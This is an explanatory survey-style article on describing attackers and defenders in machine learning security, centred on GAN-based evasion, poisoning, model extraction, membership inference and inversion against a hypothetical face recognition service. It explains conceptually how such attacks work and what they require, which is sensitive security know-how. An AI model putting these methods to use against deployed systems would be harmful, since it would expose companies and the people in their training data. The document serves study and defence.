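# Attacker and Defender Capabilities in Machine Learning Security and Privacy, Applied to GAN-Based Attacks

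## The two sides of the contest, and what a GAN is

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. In 2004, researchers showed that altered messages could get past the simple statistical classifiers in spam filters. In 2006, others found a way to corrupt the data from which security software learned to recognise computer worms. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to compute inputs that neural networks misclassify. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives this history in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a system's life at which they happen.

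A generative adversarial network (GAN), introduced in 2014, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other until one produces artificial data, such as pictures of faces, that resembles real data. Attackers can use GANs to mislead a model, copy it, or extract information about the people whose data was used to train it, and defenders use GANs too.

### A face recognition service

A company that sells face recognition might collect photographs of many people, train a model on them, and rent the model out. A customer's camera sends in a picture, and the service returns a name and a confidence score. Is the service secure?

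One attacker wants a face recognition system to let them through a door as somebody else. In an attack that NIST describes, Sharif and colleagues used printed eyeglass frames that made face recognition systems either miss the wearer or mistake them for another person. A second attacker, a rival firm, sends a face recognition service many pictures, records the answers, and trains its own model on them. A third wants to know whether a particular person's photograph was in the training set, which would reveal sensitive information if the company had obtained its photographs from a psychiatric clinic, for example.

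A guard who asks visitors to take off their glasses stops the impostor but not the other two. A limit of 100 queries a day would slow the rival, perhaps a lot, but someone curious about a single photograph may need only a handful of queries, and the impostor may have prepared the glasses on a different model. If a disgruntled employee steals the model file, the limit no longer matters, because anyone who has the file can run it as often as they like.

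The company's position matters as much as the attacker's. If every query passes through its servers, the company can look for odd patterns and cut off a customer, but if it has shipped the model inside a phone, it may see no queries.

So the question can be answered only once someone writes down a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can access, what the defender can see and change, and what resources each has. Cryptographers also prove security only under stated conditions, but NIST reports that widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and the case for most defences is that they seem to work in practice. That evidence covers roughly the attacks people have tried, which is a good reason to say exactly which attacks those were.

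### Points of attack in the life of a model

NIST divides a model's life into a training stage and a deployment stage. Splitting each stage in two makes it easier to see who has a chance to interfere.

The company first collects photographs and attaches a name to each. Anyone who contributes pictures, or posts them on a website the company copies from, may be able to get some of their own into the collection. How much they can do depends partly on whether they also control the names. NIST treats attacks without that control as a separate class, called "clean-label" poisoning.

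Training then turns the data into parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. At this stage, the attacker may target the code as well as the data, for example by altering the random number generator or a third-party library. In federated learning, participants keep their data and share only model updates, so a malicious participant can send a harmful update directly.

When a company releases a model by publishing its parameters, every attacker gets white-box access, meaning that they can examine its internal workings. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, outsiders have only black-box access, which lets them send inputs and see outputs. Companies also build on models from suppliers, who may have tampered with them before delivery.

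After training, the model answers queries. An attacker can submit a deceptive input, or submit many ordinary inputs and learn from the answers. Encryption during training does not prevent these attacks. NIST points out that a model can leak information about its training data to people who interact with it, even if that data stayed confidential throughout training.

Some attacks span several of these steps. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern in front of the camera.

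The taxonomy divides harm into three kinds, whatever the route of attack. An integrity violation makes the model produce the predictions the attacker wants instead of the ones it was built to produce, as with the eyeglass frames. An availability violation denies other users timely and reliable access to the system, as when someone floods a service with inputs that take unusually long to process. A privacy violation leaks restricted information about the training data or the model. This definition is broader than the everyday meaning of privacy, so copying a company's model counts as a violation even if no person's data gets out.

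Five attacks recur in the research on GANs:

- Evasion is giving a trained model an input that the attacker has designed so that the model misclassifies it.
- Poisoning is corrupting training data or training updates so that the resulting model fails as the attacker wishes.
- Model extraction is building a copy of a model from its answers to queries.
- Membership inference is deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data.
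- Model inversion is reconstructing features of the training data from a trained model.

Evasion violates integrity. Poisoning can violate integrity or availability, depending on whether the attacker wants particular errors or a useless model. Extraction, membership inference and inversion violate privacy. Names vary a little between authors. NIST, for example, uses "data reconstruction" for much the same thing as inversion.

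### How a GAN works

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the design. One of its two networks, the generator G, takes a latent vector z, which is a list of random numbers, and turns it into a sample G(z), for instance a picture of a face. The other, the discriminator D, takes a picture x and outputs a number D(x) between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the picture came from the training data and not from the generator. Training adjusts both networks with respect to a single quantity:

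min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, taken over real pictures from the training set in the first term and over random latent vectors in the second. Logarithms of numbers between 0 and 1 are negative, so neither term can exceed 0. The first term is close to 0 when the discriminator gives real pictures scores near 1, and the second is close to 0 when it gives generated pictures scores near 0. Maximising the sum over D therefore makes the discriminator better at detecting fakes. The generator appears only in the second term, and minimising that term over G means making pictures that the discriminator scores highly.

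For example, suppose the discriminator gives a typical real picture 0.9 and a typical generated one 0.2. The sum is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until its pictures score 0.6, the sum falls to log 0.9 + log 0.4, or about −1.02. The discriminator is then adjusted, which raises the sum again.

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, describe the training as an alternation, which in outline runs as follows:

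1. Draw a batch of real pictures and a batch of latent vectors, and run the latent vectors through the generator.
2. Hold the generator's parameters fixed and adjust the discriminator's so that the sum rises.
3. Hold the discriminator's parameters fixed and adjust the generator's so that the second term falls.
4. Repeat until neither network improves any further.

Backpropagation determines the adjustments in steps 2 and 3 by calculating which small change to each parameter would move the sum in the desired direction. In step 3, the calculation runs backwards through the discriminator and into the generator. The generator never receives a real picture and learns about the real data only through the discriminator, which is why an attacker can sometimes replace the discriminator with another model and train a generator against that. When training ends, the developer can discard the discriminator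 and keep the generator.

Ideally, training ends with the generator reproducing the real data exactly. For a picture x, let p(x) be how often it occurs in the real data and q(x) how often the generator produces it. The picture contributes p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)) to the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives the best possible score, D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). When the generator matches the real data, p equals q, so the score is 1/2 for every picture and the sum is 2 log(1/2), about −1.39. The discriminator can then do no better than guess at random. Goodfellow and colleagues state that this solution is unique if G and D can be any functions. Real networks have a limited number of parameters and learn from a limited number of pictures, so real training is not guaranteed to reach it.

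GANs are difficult to train in practice, and *Generative Models for Security* (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021) singles out two difficulties. The first is that the networks have to improve at a similar pace. If the discriminator gets far ahead, it scores every generated picture near 0, and the second term becomes almost flat. With the usual output layer, the strength of the signal that reaches the generator is proportional to D(G(z)), so a score of 0.001 leaves the generator almost nothing to learn from.

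The other difficulty is mode collapse, in which the generator produces a few kinds of high-scoring sample and ignores the variety in the training data. This probably happens because the discriminator stays fixed in step 3, so the generator can score best by repeatedly producing whichever face currently earns the highest score. A generator trained on 10,000 people might then produce only variations on a dozen of them. Each sample would be convincing by itself, so someone who looked at them one at a time would not notice the missing variety.

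### What a GAN gives an attacker

Many attacks require data that the attacker does not have. The rival firm needs many faces to send to the recognition service, but it cannot get the company's own photographs. If it has some auxiliary data, meaning data that resemble the company's private data, it can train a GAN on them and generate as many new faces as it likes. Cai, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, list easing a shortage of data among the technique's main attractions. However, a GAN trained only on auxiliary data cannot be relied on to produce faces unlike any in those data, unless something else guides the training, as the target model's outputs do in some attacks.

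A GAN also narrows an attacker's search. Suppose an attacker wants a picture that the service will label with a certain name. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and nearly every combination of those numbers looks like television static. An attacker who adjusts pixels freely may well end up with static that happens to score highly, which is no use for getting past a guard or learning what somebody looks like. With a trained generator, the attacker instead adjusts the latent vector, perhaps 100 numbers, and if the training went well, nearly every candidate looks like a face. Bauer and Bindschaedler's survey includes attacks that similarly generate a deceptive input from scratch, without perturbing an existing picture.

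"Realistic" here means only that a discriminator could not distinguish a sample from real data. That may be enough for pictures, but it often isn't for network traffic or software, where a generated sample can have all the right statistics and still do nothing because it breaks the rules of the protocol. Mode collapse is also a problem here, because the search can reach only faces that the generator can produce.

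Speed is the remaining advantage. An attacker who uses direct optimisation has to solve a new problem for every image. A trained generator needs only one pass through the network per sample, because almost all the computation is done beforehand, in training. This is worthwhile for an attacker who needs thousands of samples, but someone who only needs to get in once probably has no reason to train a GAN.

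### Two contests that are easy to confuse

Because the two networks in a GAN compete and papers call them adversaries, it is easy to mistake one for the attacker and the other for the defender. Cai and colleagues explicitly treat the generator as the attacker and the discriminator as the defender in their account of attacks, and reverse the roles in their account of defences.

This is misleading for most attacks, because the attacker usually owns both networks and trains them on their own computers. The face recognition company loses nothing when the generator fools the discriminator. Its model does not appear in the formula above, and it enters the attack only if the attacker adds a term for it or uses it in place of the discriminator. The security of the service depends on the contest between the attacker and the company. Each has its own aims and constraints, so this contest needs a separate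 formal description.

Treating the discriminator as the real attacker does more harm in defence. A company might train a generator to disguise faces in photographs, with a discriminator that tries to identify the people in them. If the discriminator fails, the company has shown only that this network, with its design and training data, could not recognise anyone. A real attacker may have a bigger network or better data. Cai and colleagues suggest that adversarial training lets researchers study security without fixing assumptions about the opponent's capabilities in advance. That seems too generous, because choosing a discriminator means making a rather specific assumption about those capabilities.

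### Tool, target and defence

A GAN can play three different parts in this contest, and a claim about one of them rarely carries over to another.

A GAN can be the attacker's tool, as in the examples so far. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024, dated 2023 in some catalogues) survey this use in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, published in ACM Computing Surveys. They cover the security and privacy threats GANs pose to machine learning systems, why GANs are useful for certain attacks, what strategies attackers can follow, and what countermeasures can work. They report that no earlier survey had sorted these attacks systematically.

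A GAN can also be the model under attack, which is the case Sun and colleagues deal with. A hospital might release a GAN trained on patients' scans so that others can generate artificial ones, and an attacker might then try to find out whose scans were used. A generator returns a sample and no confidence score, so membership inference and extraction methods that depend on a classifier's scores do not work on it unchanged. But its samples are meant to look like the training data, which gives an attacker plenty to study. Poisoning and evasion apply as well, though a generator has no classification to get wrong, so evasion means giving it an input designed to produce a bad output. Sun and colleagues mention one such attack, in which a model that should generate human portraits generates pictures of shoes.

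A GAN can also be part of a defence. *Defense-GAN* (2018), an early example, proposes using a GAN to protect image classifiers from evasion by white-box and black-box attackers. Other defenders use GANs to make artificial examples of rare attacks, so that a detector has more training data, or to model normal behaviour, so that departures from it are easier to detect.

Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many small steps, have taken over much of the image generation work that GANs did in the late 2010s, but GANs remain common in security research. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a review whose current version covers January 2021 to June 2026, found 289 publications in which a GAN contributes to a defence. The count excludes papers that only build attacks, so it does not measure how popular GANs are with attackers. It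 also does not indicate wide deployment, since 45.3% of the publications are offline proofs of concept and none demonstrates sustained use in a working system.

The review also shows that researchers often do not specify the attacker. The main threat is general or unspecified in 67.8% of the publications, and in 89.5% of the 200 that deal with detection.

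## How to describe the attacker

A description of an attacker can follow a fixed order: goal, knowledge, access, resources, and constraints. Each part narrows the ones after it. For example, an attacker who wants to copy the face recognition service needs thousands of answers from it, so the price of a query matters a great deal. If the goal is only to get through one door, the attacker may never query the service, and the description should focus more on what a guard would notice.

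In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the approach to attacks on spam filters by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and, soon after, by Lowd and Meek. The attacks altered emails but kept them readable, and the filters were linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues asked more broadly whether machine learning is suitable where somebody has a reason to deceive it. They separated attacks on training from attacks on a trained model, and Biggio and Roli based their own attacker model on that taxonomy.

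### The goal

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's goal by three properties. The first is whether the attack violates integrity, availability or privacy. The second, attack specificity, is whether the attacker wants the model to fail on particular inputs (a targeted attack) or on any inputs (an indiscriminate attack). The third, error specificity, is whether the attacker wants the model to give one particular wrong label or any wrong one.

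An impostor who wants to be taken for the manager needs the recognition service to make a specific error, whereas a shoplifter on a watch list only needs to avoid being recognised. If the service can identify 1,000 people, any of 999 wrong names would work for the shoplifter but only one for the impostor, so a success rate measured on shoplifters is a poor guide to how often impersonation would succeed. The word "targeted" is easy to misread here. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) follows an earlier taxonomy in which it means that the attacker needs a specific error.

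Error specificity has no obvious meaning for a privacy attack, so a description of the attacker's goal should instead specify what the attacker would count as success, such as how often a copied model must agree with the original.

### Knowledge

Biggio and Roli break the attacker's knowledge into four components: the training data, the features (the measurements that the model takes as input), the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. An attacker may have the real thing or only a substitute for it, which gives four standard cases:

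| Case | Training data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Limited knowledge, substitute data | Substitute | Known | Known | Estimated |
| Limited knowledge, substitute algorithm | Substitute | Known | Guessed | Estimated |
| "Zero" knowledge (black-box) | Substitute | Partly known | Guessed | Estimated |

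An attacker with limited knowledge collects data from a similar source, perhaps labels them with the target model, and trains a surrogate model to stand in for the target. The attacker then prepares the attack on the surrogate and hopes it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

Biggio and Roli argue against taking "zero knowledge" literally. Some malware detectors run a suspicious program and watch what it does. An attacker who disguises a program by inserting code that never runs will not affect such a detector, however many queries they send. They have to know or find out roughly what the detector measures. This is easier with images, because everyone knows that the inputs are pixels. An attacker can also infer what kind of training data was used, since a model that tells animals apart must have learned from pictures of animals.

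The argument is convincing for features but weaker for training data. An attacker who knows that a model was trained on faces may still not know whose faces they were, how old the people were or how good the lighting was. GAN-based attacks often depend on how closely the auxiliary data resemble the private data, so a description of the attacker should state where the auxiliary data come from.

### Access, resources and constraints

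An attacker's access includes both what they can put into the system and what they get back from it. Biggio and Roli distinguish attackers who can manipulate both training and test data from those who can manipulate only test data. For a service that answers queries, the description should also state whether the attacker sees a name, a name with a confidence score, or nothing.

An attacker's resources include money, time, computing power, auxiliary data and skill, but most papers count only queries. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses the records of a 2021 competition to show how misleading query counts can be. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but seven detectors each put the probability of phishing below 0.1. Four teams managed all 70 evasions, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team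 of two people used the fewest queries but made its last submission on day 42, after up to 84 person-days of work. The person who came third worked alone and finished on day 12, after at most 12 person-days. These figures exaggerate the difference in effort, because the winners deliberately waited to see how others were doing. The team that sent 9,982 queries had probably automated the job, and may have spent the least human time of all.

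The description should also include how long the attack runs on the attacker's own computer. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, found that some attacks look notably more successful when the comparison accounts for local running time. Training a GAN on auxiliary data uses no queries, so a paper that counts only queries leaves out that computation.

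Constraints are the rules that the attacker's inputs have to obey. Malware, for example, must still do its damage after the attacker has disguised it. Gilmer and colleagues sort the possibilities into five:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives a starting input and may change it only in ways that no human could detect.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker receives a starting input and may change it visibly, provided that the content survives.
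- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that a human would take for a real input.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload, such as working malware or a picture of some cat.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything.

Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers will tolerate cropping or an added border, so the altered video only has to preserve the content. Someone who wears a disguise to get past a guard at a door needs a non-suspicious input. The disguise can look very different from their own face, unless the guard has seen that face before.

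Once these parts are in place, Biggio and Roli can define the attacker's best strategy as the solution of an optimisation problem:

x* = arg max over x′ in Φ(x) of A(x′, θ)

Here x is the starting input, Φ(x) is the set of changed inputs the constraints allow, θ is what the attacker knows, and A measures how well a changed input x′ serves the attacker's goal. For the shoplifter, A could be the highest score the service gives to any wrong name minus the score for the right one, so the attack works when A is above zero. For the impostor, A would be the manager's score minus the highest score of anyone else.

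Gilmer and colleagues add the question of who moves first. If an attack procedure does not depend on the defender's model, it produces a fixed distribution of inputs, and a defender who collects enough of them can train a new model to recognise them. This applies to a generator that an attacker trains once and never updates, so a description of a GAN-based attack should state whether the attacker can retrain the generator.

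### Six capabilities, and a word with several meanings

The NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), lists six attacker capabilities for predictive models, the kind that classify or forecast:

- Training data control: inserting or modifying some of the training samples.
- Model control: changing the parameters, for example through a malicious update in federated learning.
- Testing data control: modifying the inputs to a finished model.
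- Label limit: whether the attacker also controls the labels of the training samples.
- Source code control: modifying the code of the learning algorithm.
- Query access: submitting inputs and receiving labels or confidence scores.

The fourth entry is a restriction on the first. The list is most useful for matching attacks to the capabilities they require. Query access is enough for black-box evasion and for any privacy attack that does not rely on knowledge of the training data or the model's design or parameters. Backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and testing data.

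Other authors separate capability from knowledge differently. Vassilev and colleagues count query access as a capability, while Biggio and Roli discuss query feedback under knowledge. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) describes an earlier taxonomy that treats even the distinction between white-box and black-box as one of capability. Two papers that assume "the same capabilities" may therefore describe quite different attackers.

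From here on, capability means what the attacker can do, which includes access, resources and constraints, and is separate from knowledge. A stolen model file changes both, since it removes the query limit and reveals the parameters.

### Worst-case attackers

The hardest choice is how strong to make the attacker. One option is to assume perfect knowledge and generous resources. Biggio and Roli argue for this because the result bounds the damage. If a model withstands an attacker who knows everything, it should also withstand one who knows less. The bound still holds if the model's parameters leak, for example because an employee copies the file, whereas a defence that depends on keeping them secret can fail.

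One malware detector shows what can go wrong otherwise. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suggested that the detector was robust because it was nonlinear, which made it hard for an attacker to work out which features mattered. But the gradient of a model's score gives that information, because it is the direction in which a small change to the input alters the score fastest. Biggio and colleagues used gradients to evade nonlinear models of the same kind. Šrndić and Laskov, whose first attack had suited linear models, later used gradients too and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

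The bound is reliable only if the attack method is good, and an attacker with perfect knowledge can still use a poor one. Testing at several attack strengths also helps. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength, such as how much the attacker may change a picture. A model that is slightly more accurate than another on ordinary inputs may lose accuracy much sooner as the strength rises, and a test at only one strength could miss this.

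### Realistic attackers

Gilmer and colleagues question whether much of the worst-case research concerns security at all, though they run no experiments. They cite 70 papers that treat resistance to restricted changes, often very small ones, as a gain in security, and they call the games in most of these papers "abstract, toy games". They argue that a real attacker can usually choose a different starting picture or make an obvious change. They ask anyone who studies such a game for security reasons to offer at least one convincing situation in which its rules would apply. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) raises a similar doubt about the usual test, which counts how many modified test pictures a network still classifies correctly, because it is unclear how that test relates to systems in use.

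Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database held over 1,600 reports, but searches for "evasion" and "adversarial machine learning" returned only two and six results, respectively. They then examined a commercial phishing detector that compares pictures of web pages. In July 2022, its results were uncertain for 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most commonly targeted domains. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that could conceivably be adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model err. The tricks were crude, including blurred logos on 23 pages, cropping on 20, and a missing company name on 16.

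This is decent evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because the researchers looked only at pages that had left the detector uncertain. An attack that made the detector confidently wrong would not have been among them. At a conference the next year, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) themselves answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

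Their account of Facebook's spam defences gives another reason to doubt the standard attacker. A post has to pass four layers, which check for automation, fake or stolen accounts, abnormal activity and finally forbidden content. The deep learning models that researchers usually attack are mostly in the last layer. The first layer is designed to stop the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks require, and an attacker whose post is blocked typically cannot tell which layer blocked it.

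Researchers rarely study systems like this. Apruzzese and colleagues screened 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 89% covered only deep learning, 63% used image data, and 20% included experiments on real systems. Only three papers gave any cost in money.

A realistic attacker can still do harm. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) tested attacks that need few resources and that phishers might really use. These attacks degraded detectors by 3 to 10%, although some detectors were immune to the most realistic ones.

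*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work on AI in industry about what outsiders could access. Of the respondents, 32.8% let outsiders send queries and see the outputs, and 25.1% gave them no access. Only 4.1% gave the access needed for white-box evasion, while 34.6% gave the access needed for black-box evasion. The training data were public in 6.6% of cases.

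They also compared the number of queries that respondents allow with the number that published attacks need, which they took from earlier surveys of the research:

| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Model extraction papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
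| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The remaining 19.1% of respondents did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume impractical numbers of queries, since most attacks fall in the middle of the range, where few real systems set their limits. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because a system with no limit is open to an attack that needs 500 queries as well as one that needs a million. On these figures, about 24% of respondents allow at least 1,000 queries, which would be enough for the attacks in 10 of the 11 evasion papers and 14 of the 40 extraction papers. An attack that needed only a few dozen queries could work within the limits of perhaps 44% of respondents.

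The mismatch is harder to explain away for poisoning. Of 16 papers, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10 to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. At most about 11% of respondents took 10 to 30% of their training data from public sources, which a stranger might tamper with. About another 30% took more, but one attacker does not necessarily control a public source.

The survey has weaknesses. Respondents volunteered and reported on their own systems, most were in Europe or North America, and the margin of error is around six percentage points. It covers only the access that companies know they give, so it leaves out stolen files and forgotten test servers.

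The dispute continues. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the realist argument to network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can neither inspect nor easily query, and concludes that most defences against gradient attacks achieve too little there to justify their drawbacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) gives the objection less weight. It assumes that an attacker without gradients would follow much the same procedure, trying random changes and keeping the best. If so, the attack would be slower without gradients, but the weakness would remain.

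### Which attacker to assume

I expect most of this disagreement to disappear once it is clear what the description is for. A claim is stronger when it holds under assumptions that favour the other side, so someone who claims that a defence works should assume a strong attacker, and someone who claims that an attack is dangerous should assume a weak one. Apruzzese and colleagues caution against taking this too far, since an attacker who knows almost nothing but carries out a very sophisticated plan may also be unrealistic if a simpler plan would have achieved the goal.

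A worst-case attacker is also the right choice when the company cannot undo a mistake. The company can patch a spam filter after an attack, but it cannot recall a model file it has published or a face that an attacker has reconstructed. A worst-case attacker is also appropriate when one expert could write a tool that thousands of unskilled people then use, because the typical attacker's lack of skill no longer protects the system.

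A company deciding what to fix next year should describe a realistic attacker. Protecting against the worst case costs money and usually reduces accuracy. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) cites the up-front cost of training a robust model and its higher error rate. If blurred logos already get through, the company should probably deal with those first. It should still test the worst case once to find out how much its security depends on what the attacker doesn't know.

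### The attacker's half of the worked example

Suppose that the face recognition company is worried about the rival firm. All the numbers below are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Copy the model (a privacy violation). The copy should give the same name as the service for 90% of new photographs. |
| Knowledge | The inputs are colour photographs of faces, and the model is probably a neural network of a common design. The rival does not know the parameters or the training photographs. |
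| Access | One paid account, which returns a name and a confidence score. No influence on training. |
| Resources | $500 for queries at $0.01 each, so 50,000 queries; 20,000 auxiliary photographs from public websites; one computer with a graphics card; 60 days. |
| Constraints | Each picture must contain a face that the service can detect. No human looks at the pictures. |

Someone with the same knowledge and access might have a different goal, so the company should also check the other attacks. The next table shows these checks for the attacker described above and for three variants, each of which changes one assumption. The entries are judgements based on what each attack requires.

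| Attack | As described | Only 100 queries | Customers' pictures go into later training | Attacker has a copy of the model file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Possible | Possible, mostly by transfer from a surrogate | Possible | Easier, because the attacker can compute gradients |
| Poisoning | Not possible | Not possible | Possible | Not possible |
| Model extraction | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Unnecessary |
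| Membership inference | Possible | Possible for a few photographs | Possible | Possible for any number of photographs |
| Model inversion | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Easier |

Membership inference remains possible under the 100-query limit because most of these attacks need only one query per record. Training on customers' pictures makes poisoning possible, even though the attacker has not changed.

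Raising the price has a milder effect. At $0.10 per query, the rival could still afford 5,000 queries, and the attacks in 14 of the 40 extraction papers in Grosse and colleagues' comparison needed no more than 1,000. Those attacks targeted other models, some of which may have been easier to copy than a face recognition model, so they don't reliably predict how many queries the rival would need.

### Common faults

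Several faults turn up often enough to be worth checking for in any paper or security review:

- It calls the attacker "black-box" and gives no query budget. In the definition by Vassilev and colleagues, a black-box attacker might have query access or might not, so the word covers everything from no queries to millions.
- It does not state what the answers contain. A name with a confidence score reveals more per query than a name alone, and an attack designed for scores may not work without them.
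- It takes the auxiliary data from the same collection as the private data. Researchers can simply split a dataset in two. A rival who gathers photographs from the web will get different people, cameras and lighting, and will probably do worse.
- It ignores easier routes. Gilmer and colleagues regard these as a sign that the chosen rules have missed something important. If a guard lets in anyone who carries a large parcel, the impostor doesn't need special glasses.
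- It assumes an attacker who has never heard of the defence. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, may succeed where the standard ones fail.

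## How to describe the defender

The face recognition company has its own goal, knowledge and budget, and a defence that suits one company may be useless to another. Attack taxonomies mostly leave out these traits of the defender. Vassilev and colleagues list mitigations under each attack, but neither they nor Biggio and Roli categorise defenders the way they categorise attackers.

One exception is an earlier taxonomy, listed in a table in the review by Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues, that is organised around the defender and mainly covers image classification. Papers that propose defences for online services also tend to describe the defender more explicitly. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes a defender who hosts the model, sees every query, has limited storage, and deletes records of past queries every day or two. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues,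 2023) lists the defender's goal, knowledge and capabilities alongside the attacker's.

The omission matters because a mitigation listed under an attack looks as if any defender could use it. For example, limiting queries is a standard defense against model extraction, but a company that has published its model can't limit queries to the copies other people run.

### Five questions

A description of the defender can follow five questions:

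1. What does the defender control? It may be the training data, the training procedure, the content of the answers, who can send queries, or the response after an alarm.
2. What can the defender observe? Some defenders see only single queries, some see whole histories of queries or the updates that participants send in federated learning, and some see nothing.
3. What does the defender know about the attacker?
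4. What can the defender afford? The costs include accuracy, computing, delay, and honest users turned away.
5. When can the defender act?

Control is often divided between organisations. An office that rents the face recognition service controls the camera and employs the guard, but only the company that provides the service can retrain the model. A defence that needs both a better camera and a different model therefore requires both organisations to agree.

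A defender usually has only general knowledge of the attacker. In Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' model, the defender sees the content of each query but doesn't know whether an attacker sent it. Defenders can still learn from past incidents which methods to expect. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. According to US prosecutors, a man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. A defender with those records has good reason to check for masks and wigs but can't tell from them who will try next.

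Biggio and Roli distinguish reactive security, which responds to attacks after they occur, from proactive security, which simulates them before launch. In their example of reactive security, spammers began in 2005 to put their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then added noise to confuse that software. Reacting takes less effort, but it is suitable only when the defender can undo the harm.

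### Controls and their costs

The table gives one or two representative controls for each stage of a model's life.

| Stage | Control | What the defender does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Data filtering | Removes suspicious records before training | Computing, and the loss of unusual but honest records |
| Training | Adversarial training | Trains on deceptive inputs with their correct labels | Accuracy on ordinary inputs, and several times the computing |
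| Training | Differential privacy | Limits how much any one record can affect the model | Accuracy |
| Answers | Coarser outputs | Returns a name without a confidence score | Customers cannot tell doubtful answers from safe ones |
| Access | Query limits | Caps the number of queries per account | Honest heavy users |
| Access | Stateful detection | Compares each query with earlier ones | Memory and false alarms |
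| After an attack | Retraining | Replaces the model | Computing, time and fresh testing |

Vassilev and colleagues describe an early form of data filtering that excludes a record from training if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. Testing each of the company's photographs this way would require a separate training run for each one, but later methods need less computation. Filtering works better when the attacker has corrupted a large share of the data than when the poisoning is slight and well hidden. A filter that removes outliers may also discard unpoisoned photographs of people who look unlike the rest of the collection, and the model will probably recognise those people less well.

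*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) cites an accuracy loss of more than 10% from adversarial training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a several-fold increase in training computation. The paper promotes a competing defence, so the researchers had a reason to choose unflattering figures. It also describes a method that preserves accuracy by adjusting the model at every query, but one version needs over 700% of the usual computation per answer, which would be a serious problem for anyone waiting at a door for the result.

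Differential privacy protects against membership inference and the reconstruction of training data. It offers no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the data, not the model. Vassilev and colleagues add that developers often choose weak privacy settings to preserve accuracy, so knowing only that a model uses differential privacy gives little indication of how well it is protected.

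The benefit of coarser outputs depends on which attack worries the defender. According to Chen and colleagues, evasion attacks that use confidence scores can succeed within dozens of queries, while those that use only the label need thousands. The difference is much smaller for copying a model. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, found that access to full probabilities had almost no effect on how often a copy agreed with the original, although it did help deceptive inputs transfer from the copy to the original. Removing the score should therefore hinder an impostor trying to evade the model more than a rival firm trying to copy it. It would also cause problems for legitimate users who need the score, such as an office that opens its door only when the score is above 0.95.

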